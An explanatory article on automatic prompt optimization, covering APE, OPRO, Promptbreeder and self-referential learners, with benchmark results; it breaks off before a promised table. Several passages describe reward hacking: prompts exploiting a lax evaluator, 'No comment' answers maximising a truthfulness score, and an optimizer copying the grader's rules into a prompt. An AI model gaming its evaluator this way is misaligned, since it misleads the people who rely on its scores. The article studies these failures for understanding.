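# Prompt optimization in which a language model rewrites its own instructions

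## How a language model comes to rewrite its own instructions

Prompt optimization is the automatic search for better instructions for a language model. A model's output depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on the text it is given. Companies that build products on a model usually put the same instructions before every input. These instructions are the *task prompt*, which chatbot makers tend to call the system prompt. Changing the weights requires a training run and access to the model's internals, while changing the task prompt only requires editing text. Since about 2022, researchers have been using language models to do this editing.

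The wording of an instruction can greatly affect how well a model performs. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), which introduced the prompt-writing system OPRO, reports tests of Google's PaLM 2-L on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. With the same weights throughout, the model solved 34.0% of the test problems with no instruction, 60.8% with "Let's solve the problem." and 80.2% with the best instruction OPRO found, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." The version of PaLM 2-L tested had not been trained to follow instructions, which probably made it unusually sensitive to phrasing. The scores of text-bison, which did have that training, varied less, from 56.8% with no instruction to 68.5% with the best one.

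Changing a model's instructions can also make a working product much worse overnight. On July 7, 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, accidentally put a set of discarded instructions back into use. They stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, and Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. JNS reported that xAI said the underlying model was not the cause. Its engineers ran experiments on the instructions and traced the behavior to three lines. One of them, in the statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. People wrote those lines, but a program that edits the task prompt makes the same kind of change many times over, usually with nobody reading each version.

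### The loop

Suppose a shop wants a language model to sort customer emails into four folders: billing, returns, technical and other. It has 200 old emails that its staff have already sorted, and it sets 100 of them aside for later. The starting task prompt is "Put this email in the right folder: billing, returns, technical or other." The search for a better prompt repeats four steps.

1. Propose. A language model, the *optimizer*, reads the current task prompt along with some of its results and writes a new version. The text that the optimizer sees at this point is the *meta-prompt*.
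2. Run. The *task model*, which does the actual sorting, works through the 100 emails under the new task prompt.
3. Score. An *evaluator* turns the outputs into a number. Here it counts matches with the staff's choices. For other jobs it might be a suite of software tests, or another language model, in which case it goes by the name of *judge*.
4. Keep. If the number went up, the new task prompt replaces the old one, and the optimizer starts again from there.

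Suppose the starting prompt gets 78 emails right. Many of the misses are from customers who want their money back for a broken device, which the staff filed under returns and the model filed under technical. The optimizer reads the misses and adds a rule, "If the customer asks for money back, choose returns." The score rises to 86, so the rule stays. The optimizer then tries a longer prompt that describes each folder, but the score is only 84, so the loop discards that prompt.

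A *prompt patch* is a proposed edit that has not been applied yet, and a *gate* is any check the patch must pass first. The only gate in the shop's loop is the comparison of two numbers. Having a person review the patch would be another gate.

In practice, loops differ mainly in what information they give the optimizer and how many candidate prompts they keep at once. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple recent example. The researchers collected the questions that the current prompt got wrong, put them in a meta-prompt, and asked for revised versions of the prompt. They kept the version that did best on a second batch of questions and stopped after three rounds.

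### Scores and what they miss

The loop raises a *proxy score*, a number that stands in for what the designers want, which for the shop is that customers' emails reach the right person. A proxy can stop working once people are rewarded for raising it. For example, a call center might find that its best staff close the most calls per hour and start paying by calls closed. Staff then hang up on anyone with a difficult problem, so the count no longer shows who is good at the job.

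A prompt loop can go wrong in a similar way through *reward hacking*, which means raising the proxy score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of doing the task better. Suppose the shop's evaluator is a script that marks a reply as correct if the right folder's name appears anywhere in it. A task prompt that tells the model to discuss all four folders before choosing one will then score 100 out of 100. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the keep step will keep such a prompt if the optimizer happens to produce one.

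If the loop tries fifty prompts on the same 100 emails, the winner will have scored well partly by luck, or because it contains a rule that happens to fit those emails. This is why the shop set aside the other 100 as a *held-out set*, test cases that the loop never sees. A gain that also appears there is probably real. The check made inside the loop is less reliable. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), a study of agents that store and reuse their own instructions, compared the validation done when a loop accepts a change with results on unseen episodes, and found that the two agreed only about 56% of the time.

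A held-out set would not expose the flaw in the careless script, because the shop would grade the held-out emails with the same script, and the all-four-folders prompt would score 100 on them too. Fresh test cases reveal when a prompt scored well by luck, but finding a flaw in the evaluator takes a different evaluator or someone who reads the outputs.

### Three degrees of self-reference

"A model rewriting its own instructions" covers arrangements that differ in how much of the system is open to change.

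1. One model tunes another model's task prompt. OPRO often runs this way, for instance with GPT-4 as the optimizer and PaLM 2-L as the task model.
2. A model tunes its own task prompt. OPRO can do this too: PaLM 2-L, acting as its own optimizer, came up with "Break this down." and scored 79.9% on GSM8K. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, had models reflect on transcripts of their own attempts and revise their prompts. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), or ACE, a model playing three roles keeps adding lessons to a growing playbook that it then works from.
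3. A model also rewrites the rules by which it tunes. In Promptbreeder, the system of Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, every task prompt travels with a *mutation prompt*, an instruction for how to alter it, and the model rewrites the mutation prompts as well. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) starts with a program whose job is to improve other programs and feeds it its own source code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, belongs here, and so does *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), where the skills for editing a model's context evolve together with the context.

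A language model can improve its own prompt in much the same way it improves another model's. In both cases, people write a fixed procedure that asks for a new prompt and compares scores. Letting the procedure itself change is a larger step, because an error in the instructions can then spread to the way the system writes instructions.

Promptbreeder rewrites its mutation prompts using an instruction that never changes ("Please summarize and improve the following instruction:"), and a fixed tournament decides which prompts survive. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that they adapt the content of the prompts but not the prompting algorithm. Rewriting the improver also doesn't necessarily make a system better at improving. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), concludes that repeated optimization does not by itself amount to recursive improvement. Systems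 have improved the way they produce updates in limited settings, but none has shown reliable acceleration.

### Before prompts: weights and proofs

The idea of a learner that edits its own learning rule is about thirty years older than Promptbreeder. In *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a neural network that could change its own weights while running. Every connection in the network had an address. Special output units could select any address and change the weight there, and special input units received the network's current errors and the values of its weights. Since the weights that controlled these changes had addresses too, the network could in principle change how it changed itself, and so on. Schmidhuber called it a thought experiment, conceded that it took a lot of computation to run and was hard to train, and said he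 aimed only to show that such an algorithm could exist. In earlier work, one network had learned to adjust a second one, but he declined in a footnote to call that self-referential, because the system could not change some of its own weights. By that standard, most prompt optimizers are not self-referential, and Promptbreeder is only partly so.

Ten years later, in *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber addressed when a system should accept a change to itself. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that switching to the new code now yields more expected utility than leaving the old code in place. Leaving the old code in place includes continuing to search for something better, so a rewrite that passes is the best available. The machine must therefore ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove. Some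 true statements have no proof in any given formal system, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931, and a real computer would also run out of time and memory before proving many that do.

Neither design led to much practical work for a long time. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, revived the 1993 idea and noted how few practical studies there had been. Fernando and colleagues point out one obstacle, which is that a network that edits its weights needs extra parameters to do the editing, and modern models already have an enormous number. Prompts offer a way around this. If the task prompt is a kind of program that the model executes, the model can rewrite its program by writing text. The loops described above also drop the Gödel machine's requirement of proof and accept a change because it scored better on some examples. This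 makes it easy to accept changes, including bad ones.

The view of prompts as programs comes from Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, whose system, Automatic Prompt Engineer or APE, is an early and very simple form of the loop. Their goal was the instruction $\rho$ with the highest average score over questions $Q$ and correct answers $A$:

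$$\rho^{\star} = \arg\max_{\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{(Q,A)}\left[f(\rho, Q, A)\right]$$

In most of their experiments, $f$ is 1 if the model answers the question correctly when given the instruction, and 0 otherwise. APE gives a model a handful of solved examples and prompts it for an instruction that could have produced them. It collects about 50 candidate instructions, tests them all on a small batch, drops the weak ones, and tests only the rest further. On 24 simple language tasks, the winning instructions matched or beat human-written ones on every task.

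APE also searched for an opening line that would prompt step-by-step reasoning. Its best line, which began "Let's work this out in a step by step way", scored 43.0% on GSM8K with InstructGPT, compared with 40.7% for the well-known "Let's think step by step." A prompt's score depends on the model as well as the prompt. In OPRO's tests on PaLM 2-L, APE's line scored 58.8% and the older one scored 71.8%.

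Zhou and colleagues also tried running APE's loop repeatedly, asking the model for variations on the best instructions so far. The candidates got better on average, but quality seemed to level off after three rounds and the top instruction mostly stayed the same, so the researchers left iteration off by default. Fernando and colleagues attributed this plateau to a loss of variety among the candidates and built Promptbreeder largely to avoid it.

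The other result came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to lead models to repeat common falsehoods. When APE searched for instructions that maximized truthfulness, as measured by a judge model, some of the highest-scoring ones led the model to answer "No comment," which is never false but rarely useful. This was a mild case of reward hacking, because the search was optimizing only for truthfulness. The researchers noticed it because they read the answers and also scored how informative they were. When APE searched on both measures combined, over 40% of answers were both true and informative, compared with 30% for a human-written prompt.

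### Why new text counts as self-modification

Whether this counts as self-modification is open to question, because the model's weights never change. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), a security paper on coding agents, counts changes to an agent's prompts and surrounding code as self-modification even when the model stays fixed. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) list system prompts among the parts of an agent that can evolve, but they set a stricter test for calling an agent self-evolving. A feedback signal must steer the changes, the changes must outlast the session, and the agent must decide for itself when and what to change, without a person approving each step.

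When an engineer runs OPRO for an afternoon and pastes in the best prompt it finds, the process meets the criteria of feedback and persistence but arguably not autonomy. An agent that updates its own playbook while serving customers meets all of them. Either one would fall outside the definition if a human had to approve every change.

A bad rewrite of a prompt persists, unlike an ordinary mistake. The shop's new rule sends every email asking for a refund to the returns folder, which is right for broken devices but wrong for a customer who paid the same bill twice. Without the rule, the model might misfile an email like that now and then, but with it the model will tend to misfile all of them until someone finds out why the billing team isn't getting them. People can read a prompt, and Lin and colleagues note that they can reverse an edit to it, whereas nobody can precisely roll back a change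 to the weights, but someone has to notice the problem first.

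## OPRO, which writes new instructions from a list of scored ones

APE improved little when it repeatedly generated variations on its best instructions. OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), published by Google DeepMind in 2023, gives the optimizer a meta-prompt that lists earlier instructions with their scores. The optimizer has to identify what the high-scoring instructions have in common and write a better one.

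OPRO can optimize things other than prompts. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* first tested it on fitting a straight line to 50 data points, with the model proposing a slope and an intercept. If the list showed the error falling from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was likely to propose (8, 4). The paper also tested it on finding the shortest route through a set of cities. With 10 cities, every model found the best route in all five test problems. With 50, GPT-4's routes were 11% longer than the best, and those of GPT-3.5 and text-bison were more than twice as long as the best. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (Guo and Bereyhi, 2026) also found that reliability falls as the number of variables grows. Prompts are a more natural fit because they are already text.

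### One step of the loop

The meta-prompt opens with the 20 best instructions so far, listed from lowest to highest score, each followed by its score as a whole number. Three sample problems with their correct answers come next, each with a marker showing where the new instruction will go. The meta-prompt ends with a request for a new instruction that differs from those listed and scores as high as possible.

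OPRO sends this meta-prompt to the optimizer eight times. The temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, is 1.0, so the eight replies usually differ. The task model then answers the training questions under each candidate instruction at temperature 0, where it always picks the likeliest next word. OPRO adds the candidates and their scores to the pool, then puts the best 20 instructions into the next meta-prompt. By default, OPRO runs for 200 steps.

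A full run can therefore produce 1,600 instructions. On GSM8K, OPRO scores each one on about 260 questions, so scoring all 1,600 takes over 400,000 answers from the task model.

The optimizer receives none of those answers. It gets an instruction's score, such as 63, but no information about which questions went wrong or how. The researchers tried filling the sample slots with questions that earlier instructions had failed on, with about the same results. They concluded that an optimizer can't identify the cause of the mistakes from the failed questions alone.

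### A run on GSM8K

GSM8K has 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions. OPRO's proxy score for each candidate instruction was the accuracy it produced on a random 3.5% of the training questions, the same ones at every step. The researchers ran the resulting instructions on the test questions only after the loop had finished.

In the main run, the task model was PaLM 2-L and the optimizer was an instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2-L. The table shows the percentage of correct answers as the run progressed.

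| Step | Instruction | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | "Let's solve the problem." | 60.5 | 60.8 |
| 2 | "Let's think carefully about the problem and solve it together." | 63.2 | – |
| 4 | "Let's break it down!" | 71.3 | – |
| 5 | "Let's calculate our way to the solution!" | 73.9 | – |
| 6 | "Let's do the math!" | 78.2 | 76.3 |
| 107 | "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 80.2 | 80.2 |

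The paper's text reports the 80.2 in the last row as a training accuracy, but its tables list it as a test accuracy, so one of the labels may be wrong. For comparison, the well-known prompt "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8 on the test set.

Nearly all of the gain came in the first six steps, from fewer than 50 candidates. The next hundred steps added two points to the best score, though they raised the average by more. After the optimizer finds a good instruction, it writes others like it, and these replace the weak ones on the list. Several steps later the list holds only good instructions, and all eight new candidates score higher.

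The winning instruction also worked on other math tests. It scored 95.3 on MultiArith and 54.3 on AQuA, where the best older prompts scored 87.5 and 48.4.

PaLM 2-L could also be its own optimizer. It had not been trained to follow instructions, so the researchers wrote the meta-prompt as a pattern for it to continue. The list started with an empty instruction, which scored 32.2 on the training questions, and "The answer is", which scored 33.3. The model then wrote similar phrases, including "Here you go:", which scored 61.3 at step 11, and "Let's do it:", which scored 75.1 at step 13. Its best instruction, "Break this down.", scored 0.3 points lower than "Take a deep breath" on the test set.

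A more capable optimizer didn't help. The researchers tried four optimizers with each task model, and GPT-4 came last both times, with test scores of 74.5 for PaLM 2-L and 62.7 for text-bison. Text-bison scored higher with "Let's think step by step." (64.4) and with instructions it wrote as its own optimizer (68.5). GPT-4's instructions were long and detailed, which may have hurt. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analyzed the edits made by several newer optimizers and found that edits adding complexity tended to go with worse results in math. That is a correlation, though, and GPT-4's instructions could have done worse for other reasons.

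### Big-Bench Hard

The second testbed was Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that include sorting words, spotting sarcasm and recommending movies. Each task has at most 250 examples. OPRO scored its candidate instructions on a fifth of them, about 50, and the researchers tested on the rest. OPRO's instructions beat "Let's think step by step." by more than five points on 19 of the 23 tasks with PaLM 2-L as the task model, and on 15 with text-bison.

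Some of the margins were very large, partly because the comparison prompt was bad for the task. On word sorting, PaLM 2-L scored 54.5 on the test questions with OPRO's instruction and 4.5 with "Let's think step by step.", but it scored 22.5 with no instruction. OPRO's instruction was "Alphabetical order of given words:", which is the first line of an answer and so suits a model trained to continue text.

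OPRO selects instructions only by score, so it can keep one that is meaningless. Another winning instruction, for questions about a table of penguins, was "Here is my new text:", which looks like the optimizer's own preamble recorded as an instruction. It scored 71.8 on the test questions, compared with 69.2 for no instruction and 64.1 for "Let's think step by step."

### Which parts of the meta-prompt matter

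The researchers changed one part of the set-up at a time, on GSM8K and on a Big-Bench Hard task of judging whether statements about sports are plausible. They used text-bison as the task model and PaLM 2-L as the optimizer, and repeated each run three times.

Listing the instructions in ascending order of score led to better final scores, and reached them faster, than descending or random order. "Large Language Models as Optimizers" suggests this may be because a language model's output resembles whatever it read last, so the best instructions should come at the end. Showing the scores also helped, because even with the list in order, the optimizer had a harder time telling how much better one instruction was than another without them. Including three sample problems worked better than including none, because without them the optimizer has little information about the task, but ten were not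 necessarily better than three.

Temperature had a large effect too. At 0 or 0.5 the optimizer often repeated the same instruction for tens of steps. At 1.5 or 2.0 it often ignored the list.

They also tested whether the loop was necessary by asking the instruction-trained PaLM 2-L, as optimizer, for 50 instructions at once. The meta-prompt had the usual sample problems and request, but its list held only the starting instruction and its score. On GSM8K, none of the 50 beat "Let's solve the problem." The loop had found the better "Let's do the math!" after about the same number of candidates. This is the paper's best evidence that the optimizer uses the scored list and that OPRO does more than generate many guesses.

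### Small changes in wording

The list is only useful if similar instructions get similar scores, and often they don't. On the GSM8K test set, PaLM 2-L scored 71.8 with "Let's think step by step." and 60.5 with "Let's solve the problem together." It scored 49.4 with an instruction that combines the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step."

A person who read those three lines without the scores would probably pick the third, or say that it makes no difference. An optimizer that learns from the first two scores has good reason to try the third, which scores more than ten points lower. OPRO draws eight candidates per step so that one bad candidate has little effect. This keeps the loop stable, but it is still impossible for a person or a model to tell how good an instruction is by reading it.

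### Overfitting

Big-Bench Hard had only about 50 scored questions per task, so an instruction could easily win by luck. Training accuracy there was often 5 to 20 points above test accuracy, and some gaps were larger. On a task about judging causes, PaLM 2-L's winning instruction scored 84.8 on the training questions and 58.0 on the test questions. On GSM8K, which had about five times as many scored questions, "Let's do the math!" dropped only from 78.2 to 76.3.

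OPRO doesn't set aside a validation set by default. The researchers argue that overfitting does little harm if every instruction overfits by about the same amount, because the one with the best training accuracy will still be the best on new questions. To check this, they split the examples into thirds in two experiments, ran the loop on one third, and measured accuracy on another every three steps. Training and validation accuracy rose and fell together. To reduce overfitting, they also suggest using more training questions and stopping earlier.

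The defense seems right for the average candidate, but some winning instructions in the paper's own results are exceptions. One Big-Bench Hard task describes people swapping objects and asks who ends up with what. The winning instruction for PaLM 2-L begins "Claire has the blue ball, Gertrude has the black ball", which appears to be left over from a sample problem. It scored 32.0 on the training questions, against 14.0 for no instruction, but only 16.5 on the test questions, against 23.5 for no instruction. "Let's think step by step." scored 58.0 and 61.5 on the same two sets, so OPRO evidently never generated that line or anything as good. On a logic task about liars, the winners for both task models beat the empty instruction in training but lost to it by up to two points in the test. With about 50 training questions, one right answer is worth two points, so a lead of a few answers can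 easily disappear on the test questions.

The GSM8K results are also flattering because, for each pair of optimizer and task model, the paper lists the instruction with the highest *test* accuracy. Picking the best of many test scores tends to inflate the one picked. This inflation probably doesn't explain a jump from 60.8 to 80.2, but it could explain a difference of a point or two between optimizers.

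### Retests on smaller models

These scores are from 2023. PaLM 2 is long out of date, and today's models reason step by step without being told to. Later work has mostly studied which models the method works for.

In *Revisiting OPRO*, Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024) ran 100 steps of OPRO on GSM8K with five models, each acting as both optimizer and task model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

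| Model | "Let's think step by step" | OPRO | OPRO's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 24.3 | 29.8 | "The correlation is present" |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5 | 32.1 | "Using the provided information, we can find the solution" |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 32.8 | 31.2 | "Let's think about" |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 39.4 | 28.0 | "The correlation is present" |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.3 | 76.9 | A long text about "the utmost precision" |

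Zhang and colleagues concluded that small models make poor optimizers. On the line-fitting problem, LLaMA-2 13B's output was a message that gradient descent wasn't working and a request for help. But size can't be the whole explanation, since the smallest LLaMA gained from OPRO and the largest lost the most. Each model also served as both optimizer and task model, so the table doesn't show whether a poor result came from a bad optimizer or from a task model that responds oddly to instructions. The 70B result points to the optimizer, though, because the loop keeps whatever scores highest and would very likely have kept "Let's think step by step" if LLaMA-2 70B had ever written it.

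They also found that the human-written request in the meta-prompt strongly affects accuracy. Four versions of it, all tested with LLaMA-2 13B, led to final accuracies between 10.4 and 31.2, so someone still has to tune that request. On Gemini-Pro, where OPRO worked, finding and testing the instruction took 21 hours, compared with 4 hours for the ready-made instruction.

*Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (Hazman, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested OPRO with longer starting prompts on four specialized tasks, such as answering questions about medical papers and financial tables. On models of 3, 8 and 9 billion parameters, OPRO lowered scores in 9 of 12 cases, with an average relative loss of 12%. In the worst case, hate speech detection with Gemma 2 9B, accuracy fell from 83 to 0. The new prompt had replaced the labels the evaluator expected, "hateful" and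 "not hateful", with "Positive" and "Negative", so every answer was invalid. On Qwen2.5 32B, OPRO raised accuracy on one financial task from 37.0 to 69.4 and another score from 37.0 to 63.2. It made almost no difference to hate speech detection and lowered the medical score from 70.4 to 56.1.

This was a harsh test, and some of the damage may come from the set-up. To save money, Hazman and colleagues scored each step on ten random examples, where the original used a fixed set of about 260 on GSM8K. A prompt with a score of 0 also survived, which is odd because a loop that keeps the best prompt should have fallen back on the one it started with. Still, small models have shown the same pattern elsewhere. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) cites another 2026 study in which standard optimizers lowered accuracy when models of 3 and 8 billion parameters played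 both parts.

### OPRO's successors on current models

Two comparisons from late 2026 cover current models, but they test OPRO's successors, not OPRO itself. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six optimizers on eight models, using 559 chess puzzles for the search and another 559 for the test. COPRO, the one most similar to OPRO, also rewrites only the instruction and learns only from scores. It had the smallest effect of the six. Its gains were statistically significant on two models, at less than one point each, and on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.2 it never found anything better than the starting prompt.

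A weak optimizer can't be the reason this time, because Gemini 3.5 Flash, the strongest chess player tested, wrote the new instructions for every model. The larger gains came from methods that also put solved examples in the prompt or told the optimizer what went wrong, but half of the models showed no significant gain from any method. The prompt that most helped Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) describes a similar problem with GEPA, another newer optimizer. A GEPA prompt that did very well on DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than hand-written step-by-step prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

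Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, tried four kinds of optimizer on qwen3.8-flash and found no gain distinguishable from noise. On some benchmarks the model already had little or no room to improve. For example, it solved all 60 problems from two years of the AIME, a high school math competition far harder than GSM8K. The one clear gain came from GEPA on gpt-6 in a financial analysis task, and about a quarter of it came from copying the evaluator's scoring rules into the prompt. Most of the searches used only five examples, with 20 more for testing, so they could have missed small improvements.

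Yang and Li argue that a better prompt can fix a model's misunderstanding of the format or the task, but can't supply knowledge the model lacks. OPRO's best result fits this. PaLM 2-L could already do most of the math in GSM8K, since a few words raised its score from 34% to 80%. It lacked a cue to work through the problem before answering, which a current reasoning model doesn't need.

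## Promptbreeder, which rewrites the instructions that do the rewriting

OPRO, which writes new instructions from a list of scored ones, relies on a request that a person wrote. Zhang and colleagues found that the wording of that request matters a lot. Since the request is itself a prompt, a loop could try to improve it too. Promptbreeder, which Google DeepMind published at about the same time as OPRO, attempts this by storing a mutation prompt with each set of task prompts and having the model rewrite both.

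### Fifty units and a tournament

Promptbreeder is a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones with changes, and discards the worse ones. Each member of the population, called a unit, consists of two task prompts and one mutation prompt. The model answers in two stages, using one task prompt in each. First it reads the question and the first task prompt and writes out its working. Then it reads that working, the second task prompt and a fixed phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and gives its final answer.

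The user supplies a one-line description of the problem. For GSM8K, it was "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral." To write the first task prompts, the program joins this description to a random entry from each of two hand-written lists. One list has 56 mutation prompts, and the other has 39 "thinking styles", general tips such as "How can I simplify the problem so that it is easier to solve?" In an example from Fernando and colleagues, the program combined the thinking style "Let's think step by step", the mutation prompt "Change this instruction to make it more fun" and the description "Solve this math word problem". The model replied, "Make up a systematic answer that makes you look quite clever." This reply became a task prompt, and the program kept the mutation prompt paired with it.

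The search then repeats three steps.

1. Pair up the 50 units at random.
2. Score both units in each pair on a random batch of 100 training questions.
3. Overwrite the lower-scoring unit with an altered copy of the higher-scoring one.

One pass through the population is a generation, and a run usually lasts 20 to 30 generations. At the end, the program takes the unit with the highest training score from the whole run and tests it on held-out questions. A typical run fed the model about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and took about 12 hours.

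Promptbreeder scores units on random batches of questions, whereas OPRO scores every candidate on the same few hundred. A prompt that is right 80% of the time can easily score 76 on one batch of 100 and 84 on the next, so the worse unit will often win. Fernando and colleagues chose random batches despite this noise because they thought a small fixed set could produce prompts that do worse on new questions. A lucky score can still decide which unit the program picks at the end, but the reported accuracy comes from questions that the loop did not use.

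### The two formulas

Promptbreeder's basic step writes a new task prompt $P'$ from an old one, $P$, under the direction of a mutation prompt $M$:

$$P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M + P)$$

The plus sign means that the program joins the two texts before giving them to the model. For example, $M$ might be "Say that instruction again in another way", followed by an order not to reuse any of the original words, and $P$ might be the GSM8K description above. The program puts the label "INSTRUCTION" before $P$ and ends with the label "INSTRUCTION MUTANT". The model's continuation of this text is $P'$.

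The second formula does the same thing one level up:

$$M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M)$$

The hyper-mutation prompt $H$ is always "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". Suppose $M$ is the hand-written prompt that asks the model to explain the instruction like a really good teacher talking to a child. The model's reply is a new mutation prompt, $M'$. One mutation prompt that evolved in the GSM8K run, "Simplify this instruction as if you are teaching it to a child", looks like the result of such a step. The program immediately uses $M'$ to rewrite the unit's task prompt, so the unit's next score partly reflects how good $M'$ is.

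A mutation prompt never gets its own score. It survives if the task prompts paired with it score well, even if it had little to do with writing them. A good mutation prompt should produce better descendants over many generations, but 20 to 30 generations of noisy tournaments leave little time for this advantage to show.

### Five classes of change

Each time the program copies a winner, it picks one of nine operators at random with equal odds. Fernando and colleagues group the operators into five classes.

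Direct mutation includes the first formula and a fresh start, in which the program adds "A list of 100 hints:" after the problem description and keeps the first hint the model writes. The fresh start ignores all earlier prompts, which helps if the population has drifted away from the task.

Estimation-of-distribution mutation shows the model a list of prompts and asks it to continue the list. One version lists the current population in random order, leaving out any prompt nearly identical to another on the list. A second version lists the prompts by score. A third lists the unit's ancestors that scored highest in their population, from oldest to newest.

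Hyper-mutation changes the mutation prompt. The program either applies the second formula or discards the old prompt and has the model write a new one from the problem description and a random thinking style.

Lamarckian mutation is named after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. The program gives the model correct worked answers and prompts it to infer the instruction that produced them. APE finds its instructions in a similar way.

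The last class mixes existing material. The program has a 10% chance of replacing the new task prompt with one from another unit, usually a high-scoring one. When the prompts include solved examples, the program also swaps these in and out.

### Telling the model the wrong order

The version that lists prompts by score misinforms the model about their order. The program sorts the prompts from worst to best, but the heading describes them as "A List of Responses in descending order of score". It also describes the next entry, which the model will write, as the best one and as more like the last prompt on the list than the first.

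Fernando and colleagues arrived at this by writing a set of prompts, making up scores for them, and measuring how similar the model's new prompt was to the one with the highest score. Reversing the scores didn't change the model's proposals, so the scores apparently had no effect. When the researchers truthfully told the model that the list was in ascending order, its proposals did change, but they were too similar to the last few entries. The contradictory heading gave more varied proposals. The researchers warn that this applies to the version of PaLM they used and that other models would need their own tests.

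OPRO found that listing past prompts from worst to best and showing their scores both helped. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because OPRO's test measured the final accuracy of a single list that is supposed to converge, so it helps if new prompts resemble the best old ones. Promptbreeder needs its 50 units to stay different from one another. It also keeps them different in other ways, such as putting random characters in front of a prompt before the model rewrites it and varying the temperature between units.

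### What stays fixed

Promptbreeder changes the task prompts, the mutation prompts, the solved examples and the temperature, but the hyper-mutation prompt $H$ stays fixed during a run. The tournament rule, the nine operators, their odds and the use of two task prompts in sequence are also fixed. Every score is the number of correct answers on human-labeled questions. People also wrote the starting lists, although the researchers show that a model can generate such lists from the problem description.

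Fernando and colleagues call Promptbreeder "self-referential" in the loose sense that some part of the system influences itself through a process that depends on the system's own state. OPRO also meets this definition, because its old instructions shape its new ones. Promptbreeder doesn't meet the stricter standard of Schmidhuber's 1993 network, in which the weights that controlled the changes could change too, because $H$ stays fixed. If another prompt were added to rewrite $H$, that prompt would be fixed instead. Since $H$ is an instruction for improving instructions, the program could apply it to itself, but it doesn't.

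The researchers acknowledge a more important limit, that Promptbreeder finds new ways to produce prompts but no new ways to evaluate them. The fixed evaluator also makes the results meaningful. If the loop could rewrite its own answer key, the easiest way to raise its score would be to make the key more generous. Fixed parts also keep the loop stable. When the researchers fed a model's output back into it with no other context, the text either diverged or got stuck repeating itself.

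### Results

Fernando and colleagues ran Promptbreeder on PaLM 2-L and compared it with two baselines that don't evolve prompts. One uses the problem description as both task prompts, and the other generates 2,000 starting prompts with Promptbreeder's method. The table shows test accuracy in percent, without solved examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | "Let's think step by step." | Description only | 2,000 starting prompts | Promptbreeder |
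|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 99.3 | 84.0 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| SingleEq | 92.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| AddSub | 74.2 | 87.8 | 85.8 | 87.8 |
| SVAMP | 86.7 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| StrategyQA | 37.3 | 15.9 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.9 | 85.3 | 81.9 | 85.4 |
| AQuA-RAT | 37.4 | 59.4 | 57.9 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K | 66.5 | 60.1 | 65.5 | 83.9 |

Evolution added 18.4 points on GSM8K but only 0.3 to 4.3 points on the other seven benchmarks. On AddSub and CommonsenseQA, entering the problem description twice would have worked about as well as the evolved prompts. Scores on MultiArith and SingleEq were already so high that there was little left to gain.

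Promptbreeder's evolved prompt for GSM8K, "SOLUTION", scored 83.9%, above OPRO's 80.2%. But the OPRO figure comes from OPRO's own paper, and the two papers report different scores for identical instructions on PaLM 2-L. APE's line about working in a step by step way scored 58.8% in OPRO's tests and 77.9% in Promptbreeder's, while "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8% and 66.5%. These differences probably come from the set-up, such as where the instruction goes and whether the model answers in one stage or two. They are larger than the 3.7 points between the two systems, so the comparison doesn't show which method searches better.

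Promptbreeder also wrote prompts for ETHOS, a set of online comments that people have labeled as hate speech or not. The evolved pair of prompts scored 89%, compared with 80% for the hand-written prompt "Determine whether a text contains hate speech."

Results on other models were weaker. On GSM8K, two versions of GPT-3.5 reached 65.5% and 63.9% with evolved prompts, against 52.5% and 53% with "Let's think step by step." Evolution also did not fully make up for a bad problem description. When the researchers replaced the GSM8K description with "Write some text", accuracy rose from 57.5% to 66.6% over the run, and with "Write a poem" it rose from 33.8% to 57.7%.

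### How much the self-referential parts added

Fernando and colleagues tested which parts matter by removing four of them, one at a time, in smaller searches with 10 units and 200 scorings. The table shows how many points each removal changed the population's average training score, so a negative number means the part was helping.
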